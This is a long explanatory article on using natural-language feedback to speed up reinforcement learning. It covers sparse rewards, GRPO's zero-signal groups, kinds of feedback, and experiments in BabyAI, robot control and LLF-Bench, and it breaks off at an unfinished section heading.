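# Natural-language feedback in reinforcement learning: faster training and human correction

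## What a reward leaves out and what words can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, in recent years, large language models that write code and solve mathematics problems. With natural-language feedback, the agent receives sentences about what it did, either alongside the reward or instead of it. A simulator, a compiler, another model or a person can write these sentences.

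The main reason to add words is that trial and error is slow. In *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments*, Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi (2024) put sample inefficiency first among the field's basic problems, because an agent needs a lot of experience before it can make informed decisions. They also regard natural language as the more informative kind of feedback a person or language model can give. How much more informative it is depends on what the sentence contains and what the reward already conveyed, as a very small example shows.

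### An agent at a locked door

Farama's *Door Key* is a gridworld, a simulated floor plan made of square tiles. It contains a key, a locked door and a green goal square behind the door. The agent can turn left or right, step forward, pick up an object, or operate the object in front of it. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose among these actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and its choices are close to random at the start of training. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the starting position until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time.

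Suppose the agent walks up to the door without the key, tries twice to step forward, then wanders off and runs out of time. Its reward for the whole rollout is 0. If it had reached the goal, it would have received 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of its allotted steps it had used, so a success at the halfway point earns 0.55. This reward is scalar, meaning it is a single number for the whole attempt, and sparse, meaning it is zero except on success. An agent that fetched the key, opened the door and ran out of time one tile from the goal gets the same 0 as an agent that spent the entire rollout pushing against the door. Farama describes the environment as difficult for classical algorithms because the reward is sparse.

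If the agent reaches the goal by chance after two hundred steps, the reward doesn't show which steps helped. A few mattered, such as picking up the key and opening the door, but most were aimless turning. Working out which actions caused the result is called credit assignment. Language models face the same problem over longer sequences, because each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as an action. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) points out that a model may produce hundreds or thousands of tokens before receiving a single reward at the end.

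### When every attempt fails

A common way of training language models on such rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same task, and GRPO scores each attempt against the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt i, and $A_i$, its advantage, sets the direction and strength of the update. (The original version also divides by the spread of the rewards, but many recent implementations omit this step.) Suppose two of eight attempts at the locked-door task succeed and, for simplicity, each success earns 1 and each failure 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Every action within an attempt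 receives the same advantage, so a pointless turn in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as picking up the key.

If all eight attempts fail, each advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. The gradient, which is the change that training would make to the model's weights, is then also zero, so the model learns nothing from these attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that every advantage is zero whenever all rewards in a group are equal. This also happens when every attempt succeeds, but then the model can already do the task. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For a success rate of 1% and a group of eight, that probability is about 92%.

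Such groups can take up most of a training run. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) analyses a case in which 85% of groups carried no gradient at the worst point of training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two GRPO variants and found that the share of problems with no correct attempt correlated strongly with lower performance (r = −0.86). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that solves fewer problems will almost by definition have more groups in which every attempt failed. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) gives a firmer argument from arithmetic. The total positive signal in a group scales with p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it peaks when half the attempts succeed. At a 1% success rate, the signal is about a twenty-fifth of that peak.

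Trainers can work around this problem in several ways, each with a drawback. They can discard the groups that carry no signal, which saves computation but never produces a correct attempt at a task the model cannot do. They can first train the model to imitate worked solutions, but this tends to narrow the range of things it later tries. Beliaev gives the model the opening part of a correct solution, adjusts the length of that opening until about half the attempts succeed, and removes it before training ends. This works well on hard mathematics but requires already having a correct solution.

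Failed attempts contain a lot of information that GRPO discards. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) documents a group of eight failures by a language model with access to a code interpreter. Four attempts used their entire allowance of 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth stopped after a single failed call. The other three ran the interpreter up to the turn limit and settled on an algorithm that tracked the wrong quantities. A programmer reading the transcripts would give different advice to the first four than to the last three, but GRPO's gradient on the group was exactly zero. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call the scalar reward an information bottleneck, because the environment often produces an error message or a failing test that explains the failure, and the reward leaves this out. They propose self-distillation,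 which trains a model to give, without feedback, the answers it gives when shown the feedback.

### The same news in different words

Text feedback comes in several kinds, and a learner can do different things with each. The table shows four ways of giving the agent at the door the same information.

| Form | Message | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0 | The attempt failed, for some reason, at some point |
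| Evaluation | "Stepping forward there was a bad move." | Which step was a mistake |
| Description | "You did not move because the door is locked. The key opens it." | Why the step failed, and that every route through this door requires the key |
| Directive | "Pick up the key before you go to the door." | What to do in this position, with the reason left to guesswork |

A verbal evaluation is only a modest improvement on a numerical reward. It can single out a particular step, but so can a reward given after every step. An agent can learn no more from the sentence "You scored zero" than from a reward of zero. Language helps more when it conveys what a reward can't, such as why an action failed or what to do instead.

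This division into evaluations, descriptions and directives follows *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), which calls the directive kind "imperative". The paper explains what each kind refers to with the example of a household robot learning where its owner wants it to recharge. "Good job" refers to whatever the robot has just done, so the robot must work out which part of its behaviour earned the praise. "You should have gone to the living room" refers to an action the robot did not take. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" names the relevant feature, and the robot can apply the feedback to any future plan that involves the kitchen. This description concerns the owner's preferences, but the paper also allows for descriptions of how the world works, as in the locked-door example.

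People do not use the three kinds equally often. In the same study, 104 pairs played a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes and a teacher, who could see what the shapes were worth, sent messages after each round. An automatic classifier detected evaluations in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and directives in only 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to simple praise or criticism as the learner's score improved. The game probably made directives rarer, since spelling out the best path was harder than naming the valuable colour. Designers of systems that learn from ordinary users should still expect many remarks like "good job", which are the least specific.

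Descriptions can also stay useful for longer than instructions. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models a teacher helping a learner to pick mushrooms whose value depends on their colour and markings. An instruction named one mushroom to pick, while a description gave the value of one feature, for instance that blue is bad. When the learner had to make a single choice with the teacher present, instructions did best and reached the highest average reward possible. As the number of later choices grew, descriptions overtook them, because an instruction doesn't help when the mushroom it names is no longer available. By the same reasoning, an agent told that "locked doors need keys" can use that advice in the next room as well, whereas "pick up the key" helps only in the current one.

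Feedback also differs in timing. Hindsight feedback concerns an action the agent has already taken: "You walked into a locked door without the key." Foresight feedback concerns the next action: "Turn left and pick up the key." The hindsight message lets the agent rule out one of its five useful actions in that position, but it still has to find the right one among the other four. The foresight message gives it the right action but no information about its mistake. Timing is independent of whether feedback is a directive, since a directive can also concern a past action ("you should have fetched the key first"). *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), a set of test environments for learning from language, further divides both hindsight and foresight feedback into positive and negative. "Do not try the door again" is negative foresight, which rules out an action without identifying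 the right one.

Foresight feedback is harder to write than hindsight feedback because the writer has to know the right next action. Xi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, obtained it from an expert agent with privileged information about the simulated world. A program wrote the hindsight sentence by comparing the learner's last action with the expert's, and turned the expert's next action into the foresight sentence. Across four simulated environments, agents trained with both kinds of sentence averaged 47.81%, against 37.95% for agents trained with no language. This comparison shows the value of having the sentences but doesn't separate the effect of hindsight from that of foresight, and part of the gain comes from the expert's knowledge, which the sentences pass on to the learner. Agents also have to use the words to gain anything from them,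 which language models often fail to do.

### Where the text enters

The same sentence can have different effects depending on when the agent receives it. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, September 2026) sorts the field by this timing into three uses of language.

Text can define the task before learning begins. The gridworld, for example, comes with the instruction "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". Text can also describe what counts as success, and a program can compute rewards from that description. Within a single attempt, text can help the agent without changing its weights. An agent that reads "the door is locked" can turn back for the key, but it may still walk into the next locked door. Finally, text can serve as training material. A training procedure uses the feedback to change the weights, so the agent behaves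 differently in later attempts without seeing the text again.

Tayal and colleagues illustrate all three with a coding agent fixing a software bug. The bug report defines the task. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises. Later, its developers collect the successful and failed attempts and train the model on them. An error message may therefore help the agent first with the current patch and, after training, with future ones. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are loose. For example, an agent that keeps written notes can carry a lesson from one attempt to another without changing its weights.

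The main concern here is training that changes the weights, but live correction also matters where people are involved. Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi treat it as a separate category, in which a person can step in at any moment while the agent is acting instead of writing all the instructions beforehand. Calling out "not that way, get the key" changes what the agent does now. Whether the correction lasts depends on whether someone stores it and trains on it.

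### What "faster" can mean

Researchers who report that language makes learning faster may mean that the agent needs fewer attempts to reach a given level (sample efficiency), that it needs less computing time, or that it reaches a higher score on the same budget. Hübotter and colleagues report all three for their self-distillation method. On competitive programming problems, it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts and finished at 48.8%, against GRPO's 41.2%. On chemistry questions, with a different model, it reached GRPO's five-hour accuracy in 50 minutes, about six times faster. The chemistry environment supplied no text feedback, so the method used the model's own successful attempts as feedback on its failures, and the sixfold speedup does not measure what error messages contribute.

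A lead on one measure may not carry over to another. On the biology questions in the same study, one of the two models reached 50.6% within an hour with self-distillation and 35.1% with GRPO. Within five hours, GRPO was ahead, 59.9% to 56.8%. Most of the early lead also disappeared against a GRPO variant that updated the model once per batch of attempts, as the self-distillation runs did. That variant reached 49.8% within the hour.

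A method can also use computation more efficiently while making more attempts. Beliaev compared methods at equal computation and obtained 1.6 times GRPO's accuracy on held-out problems with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Each attempt was shorter because it began partway through a solution, so the method made about 2.1 passes over the training problems with the computation ordinary GRPO used for one. This comparison does not count the computation used in a one-off round of attempts to gauge how hard the problems were. The number of attempts may be the measure that matters for a physical robot, where every attempt takes real time and wears out parts, but it may hardly matter in a simulator that takes little computation to run. None of the three measures includes the effort of writing the feedback, which is close to nothing for a compiler's error message and considerable when a person has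 to watch a rollout and comment on it.

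## Simulated worlds that explain a failed action

A simulator can generate feedback with little extra work, because it already has to check whether each action is possible. When an agent tries to step through a locked door, the program looks up the tile ahead, finds the door and leaves the agent where it was. It then only has to print the reason. Researchers tested this in two experiments, published in 2023 and 2024. The first took its messages from the simulator's rules, and the second compared each move with an expert program's. Newer studies suggest that much of the benefit came from how often the agents received feedback, and less from the words.

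### Turning action checks into sentences

In *Is Feedback All You Need?*, McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023) added written feedback to BabyAI, a collection of gridworlds where each episode starts with an instruction called a mission. The agent sees only part of the grid and earns a reward only if it completes the mission.

The agent receives Rule Feedback when its action breaks a physical constraint and so has no effect. The message depends on the action and why it failed. If the agent steps forward and the tile ahead holds a locked door, it gets "Not a good idea!" and is told that "the door in front of you is locked". If it tries to open the door with a key of the wrong colour, the message includes the colours of both the key and the door. Other messages cover walking into walls, trying to pick up an object from an empty space, and trying to drop an object when the agent isn't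 carrying one.

Task Feedback appears when the agent completes a subgoal. For the mission "put a yellow ball next to the green box", the program sets four subgoals: go to the ball, pick it up, go next to the box, and put the ball down. After each action, the program checks whether the agent has met the current subgoal. If so, the agent gets praise, the name of the subgoal, and a note on whether the mission is complete or only partly complete. When neither kind of feedback applies, the agent gets the fixed sentence "No feedback available."

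Both kinds are hindsight feedback. McCallum and colleagues kept instructions out of the messages so that the feedback would stay distinct from the mission. Fixed templates produce every sentence, without a person or a language model. To add this feedback to another simulator, a programmer needs access to the checks that determine whether an action takes effect, and a test for each subgoal. Most bad moves trigger no message, though. For example, a step away from the key is legal and completes no subgoal.

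### Learning from random moves

The learner, called the Feedback Decision Transformer, extends an earlier model that treats reinforcement learning as predicting the next item in a sequence. It doesn't try out actions during training. It reads recorded episodes and learns to predict which action came next at each step. To steer such a model towards success, researchers can include the return-to-go in its input. This is the discounted reward still to come in the recorded episode:

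$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later rewards count slightly less. In a failed episode the return-to-go is 0 at every step. At test time the researchers set it to 1, so the model produces the kind of action that preceded success in the recordings.

The new model can also take in the mission and one feedback message per step. A separate language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, which enters the sequence alongside the image of the room and the action. The feedback doesn't change the reward, and nothing in training directly encourages the agent to follow it.

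The recordings came from a policy that chose actions at random, which limits what the experiment can show. A random policy ignores its messages, so the recordings contain no example of an agent fetching a key because a message mentioned a locked door. The random data also weaken the baseline, because a model that perfectly imitates random moves will itself move at random unless some input marks the moves that led to success. The return-to-go does this, but a mission alone does not. Consistent with this, agents trained on feedback alone, and given neither a mission nor feedback at test time, still scored 4.96 percentage points higher than agents that had the mission.

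### Results by level

McCallum and colleagues used four single-room levels and four mazes, with 1,280 recorded episodes for each single-room level and 12,800 for each maze. They scored agents by the share of subgoals completed in 128 new layouts. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower agents trained on the mission plus one kind of feedback scored than agents trained on the mission alone. "Absent" means a constant placeholder replaced the messages at test time, and "present" means the agent still received them.

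| Level | Task | Rule, absent | Rule, present | Task, absent | Task, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj | Go to the only object in a room | −2.4 | −25.0 | +2.3 | +5.5 |
| GoToLocal | Go to one object among several | +4.7 | −3.9 | −13.3 | +5.5 |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object described by its location | +3.5 | −1.2 | −3.5 | +3.9 |
| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another | +7.2 | +1.0 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
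| Pickup | Pick up an object in a maze | +10.2 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +5.9 |
| PutNext | Put one object next to another in a maze | +10.2 | −7.2 | −1.6 | +2.1 |
| Synth | Mixed missions in a maze | +2.9 | −2.0 | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| SynthLoc | Mixed missions with location words | +8.6 | +3.3 | +4.5 | +1.4 |
| Average | | +5.6 | −4.4 | −1.3 | +2.9 |

Training with Rule Feedback helped on seven of the eight levels when the messages were absent at test time. When they were present, most of the gains disappeared or turned into losses. McCallum and colleagues suggest this happens because a trained agent triggers a different mix of messages from the one in its training data. Task Feedback showed the reverse pattern. On GoToLocal, training with it lowered performance by 13.3 points if the messages stopped at test time and raised it by 5.5 if they continued. PickupLoc and PutNext also improved on the baseline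 only when the messages continued.

Many of these differences are small for the size of the test. The 13.3-point loss on GoToLocal amounts to 17 episodes out of 128. If two agents each succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is roughly six points, and most entries in the table are smaller than that. The largest gain, 26.6 points on GoToObj, the simplest level, came from adding Rule Feedback to the return-to-go instead of the mission. The gain from doing this averaged only 1.9 points over all eight levels.

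The researchers also tested layouts with features left out of training, such as yellow boxes or rooms smaller than 8 by 8 tiles. When the agent received the mission but no messages at test time, Rule Feedback raised its score on these layouts by an average of 2.1 points, and Task Feedback lowered it by 2.2.

### Comparing each move with an expert's

Checking whether a step is legal doesn't show whether it is sensible. Xi and colleagues could judge that with their expert programs, one for each of four environments.

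| Environment | Agent's task | Source of the expert's moves | Example of hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HomeGrid | Find, fetch and rearrange objects and open bins in a house | A search for the shortest route, plus the correct action for each object | "You have gone to the wrong direction." |
| ALFWorld | Do household chores in a text game | A ready-made planner from LLF-Bench | "You made a mistake by taking the bad action", with the action named |
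| Messenger | Collect a message and deliver it while avoiding enemies | A search that weighs distances to the target and the enemies | "You are too close to the enemy", with the enemy named |
| MetaWorld | Put a wrench on a peg with a robot arm | A scripted controller, adapted to recover from disturbances | "You are making mistakes for not opening your gripper." |

In Messenger, the feedback program compares the agent's move with the expert's, measures the distances to the target and the nearest enemy, and then chooses a template. A step towards an enemy triggers a warning, even though the move is legal and BabyAI's rules would ignore it.

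The agents learned from recordings of the expert with random errors mixed in at a rate of 10–20%. These errors gave the agents examples of recovering from a mistake. At rates above 50%, performance fell sharply because the agents started to copy the errors. The learner was again a Decision Transformer with sentences added to its input.

The hindsight and foresight feedback behind the average score of 47.81 came from fixed templates. Xi and colleagues then had GPT-4 reword each template in 70 to 200 ways, depending on the environment, which raised the average to 57.95. These scores measure reward, which differs slightly from success rate because two of the environments also give credit for subgoals.

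At least in HomeGrid, familiarity with the style of the test explains only part of the gain from varied wording. GPT-4 also wrote the feedback during the tests, deciding at each step whether to comment and how to phrase it, so agents trained on fixed templates were reading unfamiliar sentences. When Xi and colleagues tested these agents with the templates they were trained on, the agents' score rose from 0.285 to 0.325, still well below the 0.442 that agents trained on varied wording reached with GPT-4's feedback.

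In HomeGrid, agents scored 0.212 without language, 0.246 with hindsight templates, 0.262 with foresight templates and 0.285 with both. In another test, the researchers forced agents into a mistake and measured how often they chose the correct action next. Hindsight helped most when the wrong action strongly suggested the right one. After a step in the wrong direction, it raised the rate from 37.6% to 46.2%. After a failed attempt to open a bin, where the agent has to choose between pressing a pedal, lifting and grasping, the rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.8%.

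### New tasks and faulty feedback

In both experiments, agents trained on a fixed set of recordings, and the researchers mainly measured how well the agents performed afterwards. The results therefore provide little evidence of how much faster an agent learns when it can practise. The closest evidence comes from a test in which Xi and colleagues fine-tuned trained agents on 5, 10 or 20 recorded episodes of an unfamiliar task. After 5 or 10 episodes, agents whose earlier training included both hindsight and foresight could perform as well as agents with less informative training did after 20.

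In Messenger, the unfamiliar task required the agent to reach the recipient before collecting the message, the reverse of the usual order. After 20 episodes, agents with no language in their earlier training scored 0.270, compared with 0.378 for those trained with hindsight, 0.464 with foresight and 0.608 with both. All of them received both kinds of feedback during fine-tuning, which favoured agents already used to it. When each agent instead continued with the kind of language it had trained on, the ranking stayed the same and scores ranged from 0.323 to 0.623.

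Xi and colleagues also removed the feedback during testing or replaced it with irrelevant and misleading sentences, such as some that named the wrong action or object. In both cases, agents trained with varied language performed about as well as agents trained without language, and sometimes better. Bad feedback therefore did little lasting harm, but most of the benefit depended on good feedback during the test. More frequent feedback also raised scores in all four environments.

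### What an expert costs

An expert is easy to obtain in a gridworld. *Minari* (2026), a collection of reinforcement learning datasets, includes 170 BabyAI datasets of 1,000 episodes each, all recorded from a scripted program that solves every level. But if a program can choose the right action at every step, a developer could let it do the task or train an agent to copy it. Xi and colleagues' agents were copying an expert most of the time, since its moves made up at least 80% of each recording.

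The feedback also required the expert at test time, because GPT-4 based its comments on the true state of the simulation and on template sentences produced by comparing the agent with the expert. The Messenger expert needs the position of every enemy, and a robot in a real home has no equivalent source of information. A human coach could fill this role, but would have to watch the robot and comment as it works. BabyAI's rule checks need neither an expert nor a coach because they use only the result of the last action, but they can't detect when a legal move is a bad one.

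### Giving the same feedback as numbers

Both experiments compared frequent messages with rare rewards, so they could not separate the effect of the words from the effect of receiving more feedback. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) compared sentences with equally frequent numerical rewards in a modified version of BabyAI. Some agents received a sentence when they completed a subgoal or attempted something impossible. Others received a number at the same moments, either a share of the total reward for a subgoal or −0.01 for a failed action. All the agents learned from a mixture of good routes and routes in which a planner had to recover from random errors.

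Across six tests of generalisation, agents without feedback succeeded in 39.1% of episodes, compared with 62.8% for agents given language feedback, 65.8% for those given numerical feedback and 64.0% for those given both. The timing of rewards mattered in a separate test. Agents rewarded only for finishing succeeded 13.7% of the time, barely more than the 12.7% for agents without feedback, while agents that received rewards at each subgoal and failed action succeeded 69.5% of the time.

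Explanations of failed actions contributed fairly little of the benefit. They raised success from 75.1% to 80.9% in larger mazes, and from 83.1% to 88.3% in rooms with more obstacles. Feedback on subgoals and wrong objects had a much larger effect, raising success from 15.1% to 68.0% when the mission involved a combination of colour and shape not seen in training. An agent could exploit such feedback by picking up one object after another until a message confirmed the right one. The researchers tested this by ending the episode when an agent picked up a wrong object, and found no noticeable drop in success for agents trained with feedback.

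These results don't rule out that language can be more useful than a number. The learner was a small network trained from scratch that received each sentence as a single compressed input. For such a model, a sentence from a short list of templates may carry little more information than a numerical code. A pretrained language model already encodes some of what a locked door implies, so it could make more use of the same message.

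Feedback helped agents learn more from limited data. With a quarter of the recordings, language-trained agents reached 50.7% on unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape, compared with about 17% for agents that had all the recordings of good routes but no feedback. Agents given numerical feedback again did slightly better, at 53.6%. But the performance of agents trained on language alone collapsed when the feedback was removed or replaced with random sentences. Agents that received both sentences and numbers, and also learned to predict the next message, kept 70–80% of their performance.

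### Messages during live training

Newer work also tests feedback on agents that learn by acting, which lets researchers measure training speed. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on two grid games. In FrozenLake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Sokoban, it pushes a box onto a target. The models received no rules, and plain letters stood for the agent, walls and goals, so the models had to work out what each letter meant. The simulators supplied short messages, such as "The agent fell into the hole". When a Sokoban move had no effect, the message gave the probable reason, that the agent had "likely hit a wall or tried to push into a blocked space".

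In each round of training, if the first attempt fails, the model reads the messages, writes a reflection on what to change, and tries again with the reflection in its input. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both attempts and on the reflection, which earns the same reward as the second attempt. When the second attempt succeeds, a form of self-distillation also trains the model to produce that attempt from the original task alone, so the finished model needs no reflection when it is used.

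No expert is involved. The simulator reports what happened, the model proposes a correction, and the reward shows whether the correction worked.

Shi and colleagues compared this method with GRPO at roughly equal computation. On Sokoban, a model with 4 billion parameters reached an average reward of 0.87, against 0.06 with GRPO. On FrozenLake, it reached 0.94, against 0.86. A different model, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 0.04 to 0.20 on Sokoban and from 0.39 to 0.66 on FrozenLake. The new method also reached higher rewards in fewer hours of training for both models on both games.

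This comparison does not isolate the value of the messages. The simulators add them to the history after every action, so the agents trained with GRPO apparently saw them too. The difference was the chance to reflect and retry, and the training on corrected attempts.

To test how much the reflection mattered, Shi and colleagues kept the second attempt but replaced the reflection with the raw history and a general request to do better. The 4-billion-parameter model then scored 0.59 on Sokoban, still far above GRPO, but only 0.60 on FrozenLake, well below GRPO. Showing a model its errors without a reflection can therefore work worse than ordinary training. The method normally saves successful reflections for later tasks, but the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on Sokoban without this memory, scoring 0.24 against 0.20. The researchers suspect that inaccurate early reflections had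 carried over.

How well a model uses an error message without special training seems to depend partly on its size. In VirtualHome, a simulated household, *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model responded to a failed action by repeating the same request 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family.

### Feedback from a model that watches

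A simulator can easily detect that a door is locked, but the cause of a failed grasp is harder to capture in a rule. *LaGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2025) uses a small vision-language model, which can process both images and text, to diagnose such failures. After each attempt by a simulated robot arm, the model processes a sample of frames and fills in a fixed form describing what went wrong and what to do next. The system converts this report into small rewards, which are concentrated around the moments that seem to have decided the outcome and shrink as the robot improves.

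On ten robot tasks with varying goal positions, the method averaged 70.4% success, against 64.6% for the best earlier method and 49.8% for ordinary training on a sparse reward. It also learned in fewer steps on almost all of the eight tasks for which Chowdhury and colleagues plotted progress. Reports in a fixed form worked better than free-form comments, averaging 98.89% success against 78.89% on six tasks, although nearly all of that gap came from two tasks. The vision-language model still sometimes described errors that had not happened.

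A record of a failed action may not be enough to find the cause. In *Fly-by-Code* (2026), a language model writes programs for a simulated flying robot and revises them after a failure, with no change to the model's weights. The model completed 48.3% of tasks when it had a trace of each run, and 75% when it could also view the scene from new angles and touch objects to test its guesses.

An accurate diagnosis of a failed action doesn't help a robot that can't act on it. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) added a small, unknown error to every movement command of a simulated arm. A large vision-language model compared the commanded movements with the actual ones and wrote corrections such as "push right, slightly". With a different random error in each episode, the robot's policy succeeded 42% of the time without corrections. Adding them to its prompt lowered this to 16%, because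 the policy had learned to follow task instructions and had never seen comments on its movements.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the policy to read the corrections, using 840 episodes that the vision-language model had labelled, with no human labels and no access to the true error. In half of the training examples, they swapped the correction for a different one and changed the target movement to match. The same scene then appeared with different corrections and different target movements, so the policy could succeed only by reading the text. BabyAI's random recordings lacked this link between a message and the action that should follow it. On nine tasks not included in this training, success rose to 84%.

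## How much a sentence can tell a learner: LLF-Bench and its theory

Each experiment with simulated worlds used only one or two kinds of message, so they show little about which kind helps an agent learn most. LLF-Bench, which Cheng and colleagues released in 2023, lets researchers switch each kind on or off across a common set of tasks. It also hides the reward from the agent, which receives an instruction, acts, and gets text in return. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2026), Xu, Nie and colleagues worked out how quickly an agent can learn in this setting and what conditions the text must meet.

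### Eight tasks with a hidden reward

| Task set | What the agent does | Maximum steps | Feedback available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Finds the best of several options with unknown payoffs | 1 | All five types |
| Poem | Writes a poem with set numbers of lines and syllables | 1 | All five types |
| Movie recommendation | Suggests titles that fit a user's preferences | 1 | All five types |
| Optimization | Searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function | 10 | All five types |
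| Parking | Steers a car into a space | 100 | Performance and hindsight |
| Gridworld | Walks through connected rooms to a treasure | 20 | All five types |
| ALFWorld | Does household chores in a text game | 100 | All five types |
| Meta-World | Moves objects with a robot arm | 30 | All except negative foresight |

Four of the five feedback types are the positive and negative forms of hindsight and foresight. The fifth is a statement of the agent's current performance, which puts the reward into words. Any ordinary reinforcement learning task therefore fits the format, with an instruction to maximise reward and a message at each step giving the latest reward. Researchers can choose any subset of the types, or have the program pick a random mix at every step. The program still computes a numerical reward, but uses it only to score the agent.

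Fixed rules generate all the messages. In the poem task, a program looks up syllables in a pronouncing dictionary and comments on each line. In the optimization task, it calculates the function's slope and describes it in words. The ALFWorld messages draw on an optimal sequence of actions for the episode, so they contain an expert's knowledge, as Xi and colleagues' feedback did.

Language models can respond differently to two sentences with the same meaning, and a developer can adjust a prompt until it suits one phrasing. Cheng and colleagues therefore prepared about 4 to 20 paraphrases of each instruction and each type of message, from which the program can choose at random. Some of the tasks themselves also change. For example, the bandit shuffles its options at each reset, and the gridworld can rearrange the connections between its rooms. On the project's website, Cheng and colleagues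 argue that without feedback, no model, however good, can solve the tasks that require learning. This is clearly right for the shuffled bandit, because a model can't know in advance which option gives the most reward. It is less convincing for the haiku task, because a model that counts syllables reliably could write a correct haiku the first time.

The 2023 paper introduced the tasks without agent scores. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models, which kept the message history in their input and did not change their weights. The agents received every type of feedback in one condition and no suggestions about future actions in the other. The researchers called scores in the first condition the "skyline" because the full feedback usually contains everything needed for a near-optimal solution, so an agent that scores well below that level has failed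 to use information it was given.

These scores are dated, since both GPT models are several generations old. The researchers also ran each model for only ten episodes per task set, except on ALFWorld, where they ran 50. With ten episodes, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so only very large differences would be detectable.

*Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) reports more recent results on the original ALFWorld, which lacks LLF-Bench's added feedback. The success rates of baseline methods range from 20% for chores that involve two objects to 95% for moving a single object, so there is plenty of room for feedback to help with the two-object chores. However, *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) questions what a success rate on ALFWorld can show about a training method.

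### A lock with better and worse displays

We can calculate exactly how much a message helps a learner open a four-digit lock. The lock has 10,000 possible codes, all equally likely. If its display shows only "right" or "wrong", each failed try eliminates one code, so a learner that never repeats a code needs between 1 and 10,000 tries, and 5,000.5 on average.

Now suppose the display marks which digits are wrong. The learner starts with 0000, keeps every digit that the display confirms, and raises each of the others by one. If the code is 3907, the display confirms the third digit at once. The next tries are 1101, 2202 and 3303, which confirms the first digit, and the lock opens on the tenth try. No code can take longer, because the learner searches all four positions at the same time and each has only ten possible digits. The chance that the learner has found all four digits within $k$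 tries is $(k/10)^4$, so the average number of tries is

$$10 - \sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(\frac{k}{10}\right)^4 \approx 8.5$$

Adding a fifth digit would raise the average number of tries to about 50,000 for the lock that only shows whether the whole code is right or wrong, while the lock that marks wrong digits would still take at most ten.

The gain depends on how specific the message is:

| Display after a failed try | Average tries | Most tries |
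|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 5,000.5 | 10,000 |
| "At least one digit is wrong" | 5,000.5 | 10,000 |
| Whether each half of the code is right or wrong | 67 | 100 |
| Position of the first wrong digit | 19 | 37 |
| Positions of all wrong digits | 8.5 | 10 |
| Position and correct value of the first wrong digit | 4.6 | 5 |
| The whole code | 2 | 2 |

If the display shows only whether each half is right, the learner has to search 100 pairs of digits for each half, though it can search both halves at once. If the display marks only the first wrong digit, each failure eliminates one digit in one position. The learner may fail nine times at each of the four positions, so it may need 37 tries, including the one that opens the lock. "At least one digit is wrong" is longer than "wrong" but adds no information, because the learner could have worked it out already.

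*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a right-or-wrong reward as a single bit of information per rollout. One bit is the maximum, and the reward carries that much only when success and failure are equally likely. On the first try at the lock, failure is almost certain, so the reward carries about 0.0015 bits on average. Marks on all four digits carry about 1.9 bits, more than a thousand times as much.

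The marks could be four zeros and ones instead of words and would help just as much, which fits McCallum and colleagues' finding that numerical feedback given equally often worked about as well as sentences in BabyAI. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related result for training a simplified language model. When the reward covers only the whole answer, making far fewer errors than the starting model can take a number of reward queries that grows exponentially with the answer's length. Accurate numerical scores for each step ease this problem. With words, though, a person can point out a particular mistake without first designing a scoring system. Song and colleagues also regard text as cheaper to obtain than complete demonstrations.

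### Hypotheses and a verifier

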